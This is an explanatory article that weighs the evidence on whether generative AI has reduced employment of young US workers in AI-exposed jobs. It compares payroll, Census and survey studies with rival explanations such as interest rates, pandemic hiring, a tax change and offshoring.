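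The estimated fall for the second most exposed fifth is 12.8 log points, up from 10.5 before. A looser rule about which firms to include gives falls of 6.8 log points for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 for the next one, both statistically significant. The larger fall in the second fifth is only weak evidence against AI as the cause. One would expect the most exposed occupations to do worst if AI were responsible, but exposure scores are crude enough that two neighbouring fifths could easily change places. The firm-adjusted estimate for the most exposed fifth has roughly halved, even though the headline figure rose from 13 to 19 percent.

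### Fewer hires, more automation, similar pay

Employment in a group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. The economists count a hire when a firm's payroll includes someone who was not on it the month before, and a departure when someone disappears from it. They total each over twelve months and divide by the number of employees at the start.

Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell more in the highly exposed ones. So young people who already have exposed jobs are mostly keeping them, while those trying to get one are finding it harder. Dallas Fed economist Tyler Atkinson reaches the same conclusion, pointing to young entrants' low rate of finding work rather than layoffs.

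A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of this without AI. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 every year. Even if nobody resigns, it must recruit 25 a year to stay at 100. If it recruits only 20, the group shrinks by 5 percent in a year, while a similar cut in hiring people in their forties would barely change the size of that age group. Exposed jobs are especially sensitive to this because many require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but answer that the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the figures for that age group are noisier.

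Their most direct evidence about AI comes from Anthropic's records of whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the handing-over measure. The gap was about 4 percent at ages 26 to 30. Above 40, it was under 1 percent and not statistically significant. Occupations where people mostly work with the AI showed no such decline, and workers in their forties did slightly better in them.

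One would expect this age pattern if AI were replacing junior staff and helping experienced ones, but it is a correlation across occupations, and Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. With Claude data from late 2025 and 2026, the result for automation is almost unchanged, but young workers in occupations where people use Claude more collaboratively no longer clearly do better.

State figures show a similar pattern. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and by less in states where they use it little. The decline was largest in the West, at about 21 percent, and was 7 percent in the South. But states with heavy Claude use probably also have many technology firms, which cut hiring for other reasons.

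The economists suggest that AI would affect young workers most because junior staff contribute mainly codified knowledge, the kind taught in courses and textbooks, which language models have also learned. They distinguish this from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. They had a language model rate how much 7,514 job titles depend on each. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation.

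Pay has hardly changed. Starting salaries for young people show no clear relationship with exposure to AI, although weaker demand for young workers should eventually lower their pay. Employers may be slow to adjust salaries, or they may be changing bonuses, commissions and shares, which the figures for base pay leave out.

### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing these changes. Their uncertainty comes from three of their own checks.

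In firms with records back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In the larger group of firms with records back to 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 to 6 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

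It is hard to decide whether to adjust for education. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. If AI replaces knowledge that people acquire at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. But if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, leaving out the adjustment wrongly attributes that harm to AI. The economists therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Among occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment declined overall, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs. This pattern is about as consistent with a problem affecting graduates in general as with an effect of AI.

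Part of the divergence also began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, peaking around mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its old level by November 2022 and then dropping another 17 points. The economists think more than a return to normal is involved, mainly because a simple return to normal would have stopped in 2022. The *Canaries Dashboard* adds that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier falls.

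The third problem is that the gap is much larger in ADP's records than in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the latest year of survey data in the study, the survey shows a gap of 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's records show a gap of 13 points for the same period.

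Most of the disagreement between the ADP records and the survey comes from education, health care and public administration, where the records show exposed young workers falling 7 points behind and the survey shows them 25 points ahead. In professional, information and financial services the two sources almost agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. The survey's population estimates changed in 2024. Using raw counts of respondents instead widens the survey's overall gap to about 5 points, still well below the 13 points in the ADP records.

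The decline looks real in the industries people worry about most, but the 19 percent figure probably overstates it for the whole country, because ADP's clients are larger than average and have more jobs exposed to AI. The study's main sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, so it would miss young people who went to new or smaller companies, although the results are similar when firms can enter and leave the sample. Because the raw records are confidential, outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on them. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.

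### Government records by industry and state

Government records that link employers to their employees provide an independent check. Lee Tucker used them to study workers aged 22 to 24 in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Tucker divided the private economy into groups such as "insurance in Ohio" and ranked them by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, young workers' employment fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries.

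Tucker found that young workers' employment fell mainly because hiring dropped, as in the ADP data, and that the drop in hiring appeared in most sectors of the economy. The hiring rate largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against the number of young workers employed, which had fallen. A firm with 1,000 young employees that hires 100 a year has a hiring rate of 10 percent. If it shrinks to 880 and hires 88, the rate is still 10 percent, but the firm has not replaced the 120 jobs it lost.

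Tucker also estimated that monetary policy, meaning unexpected interest-rate changes up to 2023, caused at most a quarter of the relative decline up to mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points. Some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. However, hiring to replace young people who had left dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, compared with hiring to replace older workers in the same industries. Few firms had adopted ChatGPT by then, so the timing of the drop is hard to explain by AI alone.

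Industry records measure AI exposure less precisely than ADP's payroll records. They count a bank's security guard as exposed and miss a hospital billing clerk if hospitals as a whole score low on exposure. But they don't depend on which firms use ADP for payroll.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extended the Census comparison to the end of 2025 in 21 states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 14 log points in exposed industries and rose by 8 in the others. Employment of 35- to 44-year-olds in exposed industries rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. To remove anything that affected workers of all ages in exposed industries, Meng and Chen subtracted the gap between exposed and other industries for older workers from the same gap for younger workers. They found a relative fall of 17.8 log points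 for the young.

They then made the same calculation for two past recessions. The relative fall was 16.8 log points after 2001 and 19.3 after 2008, before generative AI existed. Young workers in these industries evidently suffer most when employers cut back. But in both recessions the number of older workers in exposed industries also fell, which did not happen this time. The United States was also not in a recession between 2022 and 2025, and the recent fall is larger than in most past periods without a downturn.

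Meng and Chen's other checks weaken the case. When they randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, gaps as large as the real one appeared about 12 percent of the time. In the household survey, using data to September 2026, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 12.7 log points in relative terms, though their number hardly changed. When the researchers gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, the relative fall shrank to 2 log points and could easily have been due to chance.

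### Evidence from online profiles

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms rather than occupations or industries, using résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build the technology into the firm's work. Junior employment declined sharply after adoption. AI World reports that junior hiring at these firms slowed from the first quarter of 2023 while senior employment kept growing, and that workers from mid-ranking educational backgrounds were affected most.

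Identifying AI adopters by their job advertisements comes closer to measuring actual use of AI than an exposure score does. But firms choose whether to adopt, and a software company that hired too many juniors in 2021 might in 2023 stop recruiting them and advertise for AI specialists. Junior hiring would then slow after adoption, but not because of it. A job advertisement also shows that a firm intends to use AI, not that the AI does a junior's work.

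Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) also found declines in entry-level employment in work exposed to AI in the United Kingdom, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who note that it too relied on LinkedIn data. American tax or immigration policy cannot explain a British decline, but higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom could, because Britain had both.

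### How much a youth gap moves the national rate

The 19 percent gap can be turned into a rough number of people:

1. About 159 million Americans had a job in November 2022. People aged 22 to 25 are about 9 percent of the labour force, by the Dallas Fed economists' figure that Courier Texas reports, so roughly 14.3 million of those workers were in that age group.
2. In ADP's sample, 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which would be 8.2 million nationally.
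3. Employment in those jobs fell by 11 percent when it would otherwise have risen by 10 percent. The shortfall is 21 percent of 8.2 million, or 1.7 million jobs.

This is a high estimate, because ADP's firms have more exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Not all of these people would be out of work, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2 percent. If employment in exposed jobs had also fallen by 2 percent instead of 11, about 700,000 more young people would have worked in them and 700,000 fewer in other jobs. On that reading, AI or something else moved 700,000 young people into different work without making anyone unemployed.

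The table shows what each assumption would do to the national unemployment rate, with a labour force of 170.5 million.

| Assumption | Extra unemployed | Effect on the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.7 million are unemployed | 1.7 million | 1.0 points |
| A quarter of them are | 430,000 | 0.25 points |
| A quarter are, and the gap is a sixth as large, as in the Census survey | 70,000 | 0.04 points |
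| All found other work, went back to study or stopped looking | 0 | 0 |

The first row is almost certainly wrong. About 15 million people aged 22 to 25 are in the labour force, so 1.7 million more unemployed would raise their unemployment rate by 11 percentage points. The lower rows fit better with Fairlie and Wu, who found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, even relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

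Each additional percentage point of unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds adds only about 0.09 points to the national rate. A two-point rise in their rate would be very noticeable to graduates looking for work, but it would raise the national rate by less than 0.2 points, about the sampling error of a single month. The ADP study is therefore consistent with a 4.0 percent unemployment rate. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on the national rate so far was slight. Similarly, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found that Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 later hired fewer people, but these firms were too small to affect the country's total employment.

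The ADP figures are also the closest thing to a test of the other part of Amodei's forecast, that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs will be lost within five years. Young people in exposed occupations only roughly match the group he meant, since some entry-level workers are older and some young workers are not in entry-level jobs. Employment among these young people was falling by 3 to 4 percent a year in mid-2026. At 4 percent a year, 18 percent of the jobs would be gone after five years. Losing half would require a fall of about 13 percent a year, three to four times as fast.

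## Interest rates, pandemic hiring and other rival explanations

Payroll records show that young people have lost ground in jobs exposed to AI, but they don't show why. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and by summer 2023 had raised them by more than five percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring boom. Higher rates, this reversal and AI probably all affected programmers and analysts more than cooks or roofers. This creates what economists call an identification problem, because a comparison of exposed and less exposed workers before and after November 2022 measures the combined effect of all three.

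In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) report that about 38 percent of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

### Unemployment claims and the interest rate

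*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses state records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits in a given month. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home, then narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations began rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards.

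They then tested whether the interest rate could account for the narrowing. Their model includes an interaction term, which allows the effect of exposure to depend on the interest rate. Leaving out the parts that are the same for all occupations, it is

log₁₀(risk) = −0.467 × exposure + 0.075 × exposure × interest rate

At an interest rate of zero, an occupation with the maximum exposure of 1 has 10^(−0.467) = 0.34 times the risk of an occupation with exposure 0, or 66 percent less. At a rate of 5 percent, it has 10^(−0.092) = 0.81 times the risk, or 19 percent less. Rising interest rates could therefore account for most of the narrowing of the gap without any effect from AI.

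Frank and colleagues also ran the model a researcher might use if they suspected only ChatGPT, with a term for exposure after its release but no interaction with the interest rate. The coefficient on that term was 0.261 and highly significant, which implies that the risk for computer and mathematical occupations (exposure 0.74) rose by about 50 percent relative to construction (0.07). With the interest-rate interaction included, the coefficient fell to −0.110 and was no longer significant.

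This does not prove that interest rates were the cause. The Fed's rate was above 3 percent in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to separate the effect of high rates from that of ChatGPT in these data. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not interpret the result causally. The model's estimate for interest rates would also include the effect of anything else that changed in 2022 and lasted, such as the end of the hiring boom. Part of the narrowing may be a return to normal, because risk after ChatGPT's release was close to its pre-pandemic level.

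Benefit claims also reveal little about the young people in the payroll studies, because graduates whom nobody has hired usually cannot claim.

### Graduates and job advertisements

Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to compare each graduating class's share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs. If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of all jobs started in a month but 8 percent of the most exposed ones, its gap would be −20 percent. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. They took more than their share of exposed jobs in the first four months after graduation, and this lead disappeared after about six months. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse. Their shortfall began before ChatGPT's release and changed little when it came out.

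The same classes also fell short in well-paid jobs, which suggests a problem for graduates in general rather than one specific to AI. But the measure is relative, so a class could fall short in jobs exposed to AI even if office employers had not cut back, for example if restaurants reopening after the pandemic hired unusually many recent graduates.

Graduates of 2023 and 2024 whose first job was exposed to AI seemed to have searched for longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. But the job records end in December 2024, so they cover less time for the latest classes. The reversal disappeared when the researchers looked only at jobs that started within 12 months of graduation.

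Iscenko and Curto Millet examined more than 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. In their view, this led to a later fall in employment as firms stopped replacing people who left. Advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. Frank and colleagues report that researchers at the New York Fed reached a similar conclusion using a different measure of exposure.

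If AI were replacing junior staff first, junior advertisements should fall faster. However, an employer can advertise a junior post and give it to someone with five years' experience, so advertisements are an imperfect guide to who gets hired. The Burning Glass Institute found that entry-level posts became a smaller share of advertisements in industries where AI is widespread, but that finding covers the year to June 2026, mostly after these data end.

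Timing is also a problem for the interest-rate explanation, because the Fed's rate was still below 1 percent when job advertisements peaked in April 2022, and higher rates usually take months to affect hiring. Companies may have advertised fewer jobs because they expected rates to rise, but the end of the pandemic boom would fit the date at least as well.

Both studies have links to companies that sell AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund the other study.

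### Whether exposed jobs are sensitive to interest rates

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford replied in February 2026 with a follow-up to their payroll study, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. It compares each occupation's exposure to AI with estimates of how strongly its employment responds to interest rates. On average, more exposed occupations were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little exposure to AI. The paper also splits occupations into two halves by interest-rate sensitivity. In both halves, young people's employment fell more in the most exposed occupations than in the average one.

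The estimates come from a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, because it found that monetary policy hits workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. The two readings may be compatible, since a 2020 study could not have measured exposure to today's language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are for broad occupations and do not separate out young workers, who may be more sensitive to monetary policy than others in the same job.

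Government records give some support to the Stanford economists. Tucker found that highly exposed industries were not, on average, particularly sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and that those changes explained at most a quarter of the youth decline. Meng and Chen tried a similar test, but their measure of interest-rate sensitivity was too weak to rule out an effect. When they excluded the fifth of occupations most sensitive to the business cycle, the youth gap in the household survey shrank from 12.7 to 9.2 log points and was no longer statistically significant.

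The Fed began cutting interest rates in September 2024 and had lowered its rate by 1.75 percentage points by the end of 2025, but the youth gap in the payroll records kept widening until at least June 2026. This is the best evidence against high rates as the main cause, because if they were, the gap should at least have stopped growing.

Hiring in general has not recovered either, so a broad slowdown could still explain much of the gap. Employers hired 4.4 people a month for every 100 employees in the year to spring 2022 and 3.3 in the year to March 2026, about the same as in 2013, according to *Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Between 2023 and 2026 the hiring rate fell most in leisure and hospitality, and less than average in the industries where young graduates tend to work. Chatbots are unlikely to have reduced the hiring of waiters. But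 these are broad industries, and a general slowdown does not rule out an additional decline in particular office jobs.

### When the decline began

The date of the decline depends on what researchers measure.

| Evidence | Approximate start |
|---|---|
| Graduates' entry into exposed jobs (Frank and colleagues) | 2021 to early 2022 |
| Unemployment claims (Frank and colleagues) | Early 2022 |
| Job advertisements (Iscenko and Curto Millet) | Spring 2022 |
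| Hires of young people in exposed industries (Tucker) | ChatGPT's release, late 2022 |
| Payroll records, compared within firms (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 |
| Household survey, young workers (Meng and Chen) | Mid-2025 |

Delay explains part of the spread. Employers withdraw job advertisements first, then hiring falls, and employment falls only as people leave without being replaced. But this delay can hardly last three years.

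Generative AI cannot have started a decline that began in early 2022. GitHub Copilot, which completes lines of code, did not become generally available until June 2022. Frank and colleagues point out that unemployment risk was also rising in office support and legal work, where Copilot was of little use.

A decline that began at ChatGPT's release is also hard to attribute to AI, because firms could not have reorganised so quickly. The models of late 2022 often made things up. Developers could not build products on ChatGPT's model until March 2023, and a version with data protection for businesses came out only that August. Yet almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. According to Census Bureau figures they cite, even at the end of 2023 fewer than 10 percent of large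 firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

A start in 2024 or later fits much better with what AI could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. The length of task that AI can complete half of the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The effect of such a technology on jobs would likely start small and grow.

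However, the first statistically significant result can come well after a decline begins. The household survey shows a relative fall of only 1.8 log points for young workers between November 2022 and June 2025, followed by 12.7 points from July 2025 to September 2026. In the earlier period, the survey could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points or more. The 2024 date comes from the regression that compares workers within firms, and that regression became less stable in the August revision.

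The dates suggest two overlapping declines, one that began in 2022, mostly because the pandemic boom ended and interest rates rose, and another that began in 2024 or 2025, possibly because of AI.

Employers might also react to AI before it can do the work. Firms hire trainees partly for the work they will do a few years later, so a manager impressed by ChatGPT in December 2022 could have cancelled a graduate scheme immediately. This could explain a fall in hiring that began when ChatGPT was released, but not one that began eight months earlier.

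The evidence for such a reaction is weak. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers had underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. They raised their estimates but didn't change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity and new kinds of job instead. But employers' stated plans may not match what they do when budgets are tight.

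### Pandemic hiring and remote work

Employment in the information industry, which includes software publishers, fell by 8.5 percent between 2023 and 2026, but in 2026 it was only 2 percent below its 2019 level. Most of the fall reversed earlier growth. The industry employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates, and the wider high-tech sector, which employs about a tenth of them, has shrunk by just 0.7 percent since 2023. These figures from the Economic Policy Institute make it unlikely that the technology industry alone explains graduates' difficulties.

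The payroll gap also extends beyond technology. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that it remains "if you take out the entire tech industry". Young workers in exposed jobs have fallen well below their relative position before the pandemic, which the end of the hiring boom alone does not easily explain.

Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn by sitting next to experienced colleagues. A company whose staff work from home may find trainees more expensive to teach, so it may hire experienced people instead. Most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Tucker mentions remote work as a possible reason some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.

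Remote work spread in 2020, when young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs was rising relative to their employment in other jobs. It could have caused the later fall only if employers took a couple of years to notice the drawbacks of training people remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between exposed and other jobs remained after they adjusted for whether people could do the work from home.

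### More graduates, a tax change and offshoring

The Economic Policy Institute reports that a growing share of young graduates are looking for work and that their employment has not kept pace. This could raise graduate unemployment even if AI had no effect, but it doesn't explain the payroll gap well. If the supply of graduates grew and demand for them stayed the same, more of them would find office jobs, at lower pay. The payroll records instead show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, at roughly the same pay, which looks more like weaker demand.

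Weaker demand for graduates in general is more plausible, and it would explain why the payroll gap shrinks when the Stanford economists adjust for education. The household survey provides some evidence against this explanation. Among college graduates, Meng and Chen found a relative fall of 12.2 log points for young people in exposed jobs, almost the same as across all education levels, but the sample is too small for the result to be statistically significant. The Economic Policy Institute also reports that young graduates today are less likely to be in jobs that don't require a degree than they were even in 2017.

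AI could also make it harder for graduates to get a first job without replacing anyone. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* uses job advertisements to measure employers' demand for AI skills. It concludes that the business cycle matters most for young workers, but that growing demand for these skills has raised the requirements for entry-level jobs, which explains a meaningful share of young workers' recent difficulties.

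The tax explanation concerns Section 174 of the US tax code, which from 2022 required companies to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of immediately. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million in 2022 and spent it all on developers. Under the old rule it would have had no taxable profit, but under the new one it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the rules treated the money as spent halfway through the year. It would owe 21 percent tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, with no cash left to pay it.

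This would discourage a small software company from hiring, and the timing fits the fall in hiring. Frank and colleagues call it a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The tax change cannot explain why firms hired fewer young customer service workers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the payroll gap kept widening for at least another eleven months.

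Offshoring is harder to dismiss, because a manager who can describe work precisely enough for an AI system, such as answering customer queries or writing routine code, could often give it to a contractor abroad instead. The finding that young workers did worst in jobs based on codified knowledge therefore fits offshoring as well as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results broadly hold when they consider outsourcing, but they cannot tell from payroll records of American employees whether the same company hired more people in another country.

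None of these rival explanations readily predicts that young people would do worse mainly in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude rather than work through them with it. This pattern is therefore one of the better arguments for AI as a cause. However, Meng and Chen could not confirm the pattern in the household survey, where the difference was in the same direction but was imprecise and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

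### Young workers after 2001 and 2008

A similar youth gap opened after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and Meng and Chen split each episode into four groups. The table shows each group's change in employment in log points, using the same 21 states and industry classification. "Young" means ages 22 to 24 and "older" means 35 to 44.

| Group | After 2001 | After 2008 | Up to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
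| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |

A youth gap in these industries is therefore not a distinctive sign of AI, but one this large is unusual outside a recession. In 30 overlapping three-year periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019, the corresponding gap was almost always between −8.4 and +8.3 log points, compared with −17.8 now.

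The recent episode resembles the aftermath of 2001 more than that of 2008. A drop in lasting hires lowered young workers' relative employment by 14.8 log points this time and 14.3 after 2001, but only 3.0 after 2008. Departures lowered it further, while movement between age groups and differences in definitions offset some of the fall. The early 2000s also followed a technology boom that collapsed in 2000, so the resemblance gives some support to the over-hiring explanation. But the estimates are imprecise, and Meng and Chen chose this breakdown after seeing their main results.

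### Tests that would separate AI from the cycle

Frank and colleagues' equation implies that a fully exposed occupation has an unemployment risk 19 percent below that of an unexposed one when the Fed's interest rate is 5 percent, and 38 percent below when it is 3.5 percent. The rate had fallen to about 3.5 percent by the end of 2025, just after their data end. If newer claims data show that the gap has not widened again, interest rates will look like a much weaker explanation.

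A recovery in hiring would be a better test of whether a general slowdown explains the gap. About a quarter of the 22-to-25 age group is replaced every year, so if employers went back to hiring young people as before, a 19 percent gap should shrink by roughly five points a year. If hiring recovered in restaurants, hospitals and shops but the gap in AI-exposed office jobs did not close, AI or offshoring would be a more likely cause. A recession would make the question harder to answer, since all these explanations predict that young office workers would lose jobs.

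Comparing countries could help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because AI reached many countries at the same time while their interest rates followed different paths. The Bank of Japan, for example, kept its main interest rate below zero until March 2024. If young Japanese workers in jobs exposed to AI also lost ground in 2023, American monetary policy could not be the main cause, although differences in AI use and Japan's shortage of young workers would complicate the comparison.

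Researchers could also compare the order in which occupations decline with the order in which AI becomes able to do their work. If AI is the cause, entry-level hiring in an occupation should weaken soon after the models become reliable at its main tasks, regardless of interest rates. Hiring in customer service, programming and accounting should therefore fall at different times. A slowdown caused by interest rates would not be expected to follow that order.

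All of these tests infer AI's effect from where and when jobs disappear. Meng and Chen want records that link a firm's hiring, replacement and dismissal decisions to its use of AI, measured before the firm made those decisions.

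## Firms that adopted AI, and layoffs blamed on it

Records linking a company's use of AI to its staffing exist for some employers in Denmark and the United States. Researchers who use these records first have to decide which companies count as AI users. Estimates of the share of US firms that use AI range from about a fifth to nearly four fifths.

### How many firms and workers use AI

| Source | Who it covers | Share using AI |
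|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of businesses | Firms | About 20% |
| National household survey | Employed people, at work | Over 40% |
| Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software | Its own clients, if they pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Firms, with large employers counting for more | 78% |

The last figure comes from the Atlanta Fed (2026). SIEPR collected the other three in mid-2026. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. A hypothetical economy might have 80 firms with 10 workers each and 20 firms with 200 workers each, where only the large firms use AI and only half of their staff use it themselves. In that economy, 20 percent of firms use AI, those firms employ 83 percent of all workers, and 42 percent of workers use it themselves. These percentages are close to the real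 ones.

Technology companies are overrepresented among Ramp's clients, and they buy AI more often than other firms do. Ramp's data also cover only payments, so they miss firms whose staff use only free chatbots. Federal Reserve researchers who reviewed the surveys saw good reasons to favour the low Census estimate, which draws on a national sample. They also showed that the gaps between surveys narrow considerably when each is weighted by employment.

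The Census series is a poor measure of growth in AI use because the question changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and since then it has asked about any use. A firm whose accountants used a chatbot to summarise documents throughout 2025 could have answered no in October and yes in December.

None of these figures measures how much firms use AI. SIEPR reports that most adopters use it in only one or two parts of the business, or use it widely but rarely. A bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot and an insurer that uses AI to handle its customer enquiries both count as adopters. Any comparison of adopters with other firms therefore groups the few adopters that could have replaced workers with AI together with the many that could not.

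### Danish chatbot users

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses two surveys of Danish workers, from late 2023 and 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that seem vulnerable to AI, including accounting, software development and customer support. The researchers linked the answers to official records of employers, pay and hours, then used difference-in-differences to estimate how adopting chatbots had changed pay and hours for individual workers and whole workplaces.

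*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no significant effect of AI on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations studied. The result was the same for intensive users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested heavily and people in early-career jobs. According to FlowingData (2025), the margin of error excluded average effects larger than 1 percent. A later summary of the paper puts the limit at 2 percent after two years.

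The Danish study could have missed a 2 percent loss of hours, equal to one job in a workplace with 50 full-time staff, but not a much larger loss. In Meng and Chen's extreme case, where American employers turn every saved hour into job cuts, the most exposed occupations would have lost about 4 percent of their jobs relative to the least exposed. The study should have detected a loss of that size if Danish employers had saved as much time and cut jobs in the same way.

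Danish offices were using AI, so a lack of adoption does not explain the null result. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the 2026 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report that most employers in exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives, that workers saw productivity benefits and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. Workers who adopted chatbots also changed occupation more often. In RFBerlin's summary of the research, which has the same title, Humlum warns that headline employment and wage figures "will miss the transformation already underway". According to the summary, the moves between occupations fit the view that AI may help people into better-paid jobs.

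There are two reasons not to extend this result further. First, the surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents were common, and a chatbot that drafts text for an employee is much less of a substitute for that employee than an agent is. Second, like any difference-in-differences, the comparison would miss harm that reached users and non-users equally. Pay and hours can also hold steady while hiring weakens, and Bonin and colleagues found slower hiring at Danish firms.

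### Firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched the AI purchases of 21,559 US firms, taken from Ramp's card and bill payment data, with workforce records from the employment-data company Revelio Labs. Employment at the firms that spent most on AI rose by roughly 10 percent in the two years after adoption, and entry-level employment rose by 12 percent. Firms that spent little saw no statistically significant change.

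According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, heavy adopters' monthly AI bill over the first three months came to $33.67 for each employee on average, compared with $2.78 at light adopters. Growth at the heavy adopters was spread across engineering, sales, administration and customer service. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* describes the study as an improvement on exposure scores and surveys because it uses records of what firms paid for. That is an advantage, although payment records don't show what employees do with the software.

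Firms choose when to adopt AI, which makes its effect on hiring hard to measure. Suppose a software start-up raises $20 million from investors in January, buys AI subscriptions for everybody in February, and hires 30 people by December. Its headcount grew after it adopted AI, but the investors' money paid for both. Economists call this a selection problem, meaning that the firms that adopt first differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Checking for differences in hiring trends before adoption would not reveal the problem here, because the start-up's growth and its AI spending began at almost the same time.

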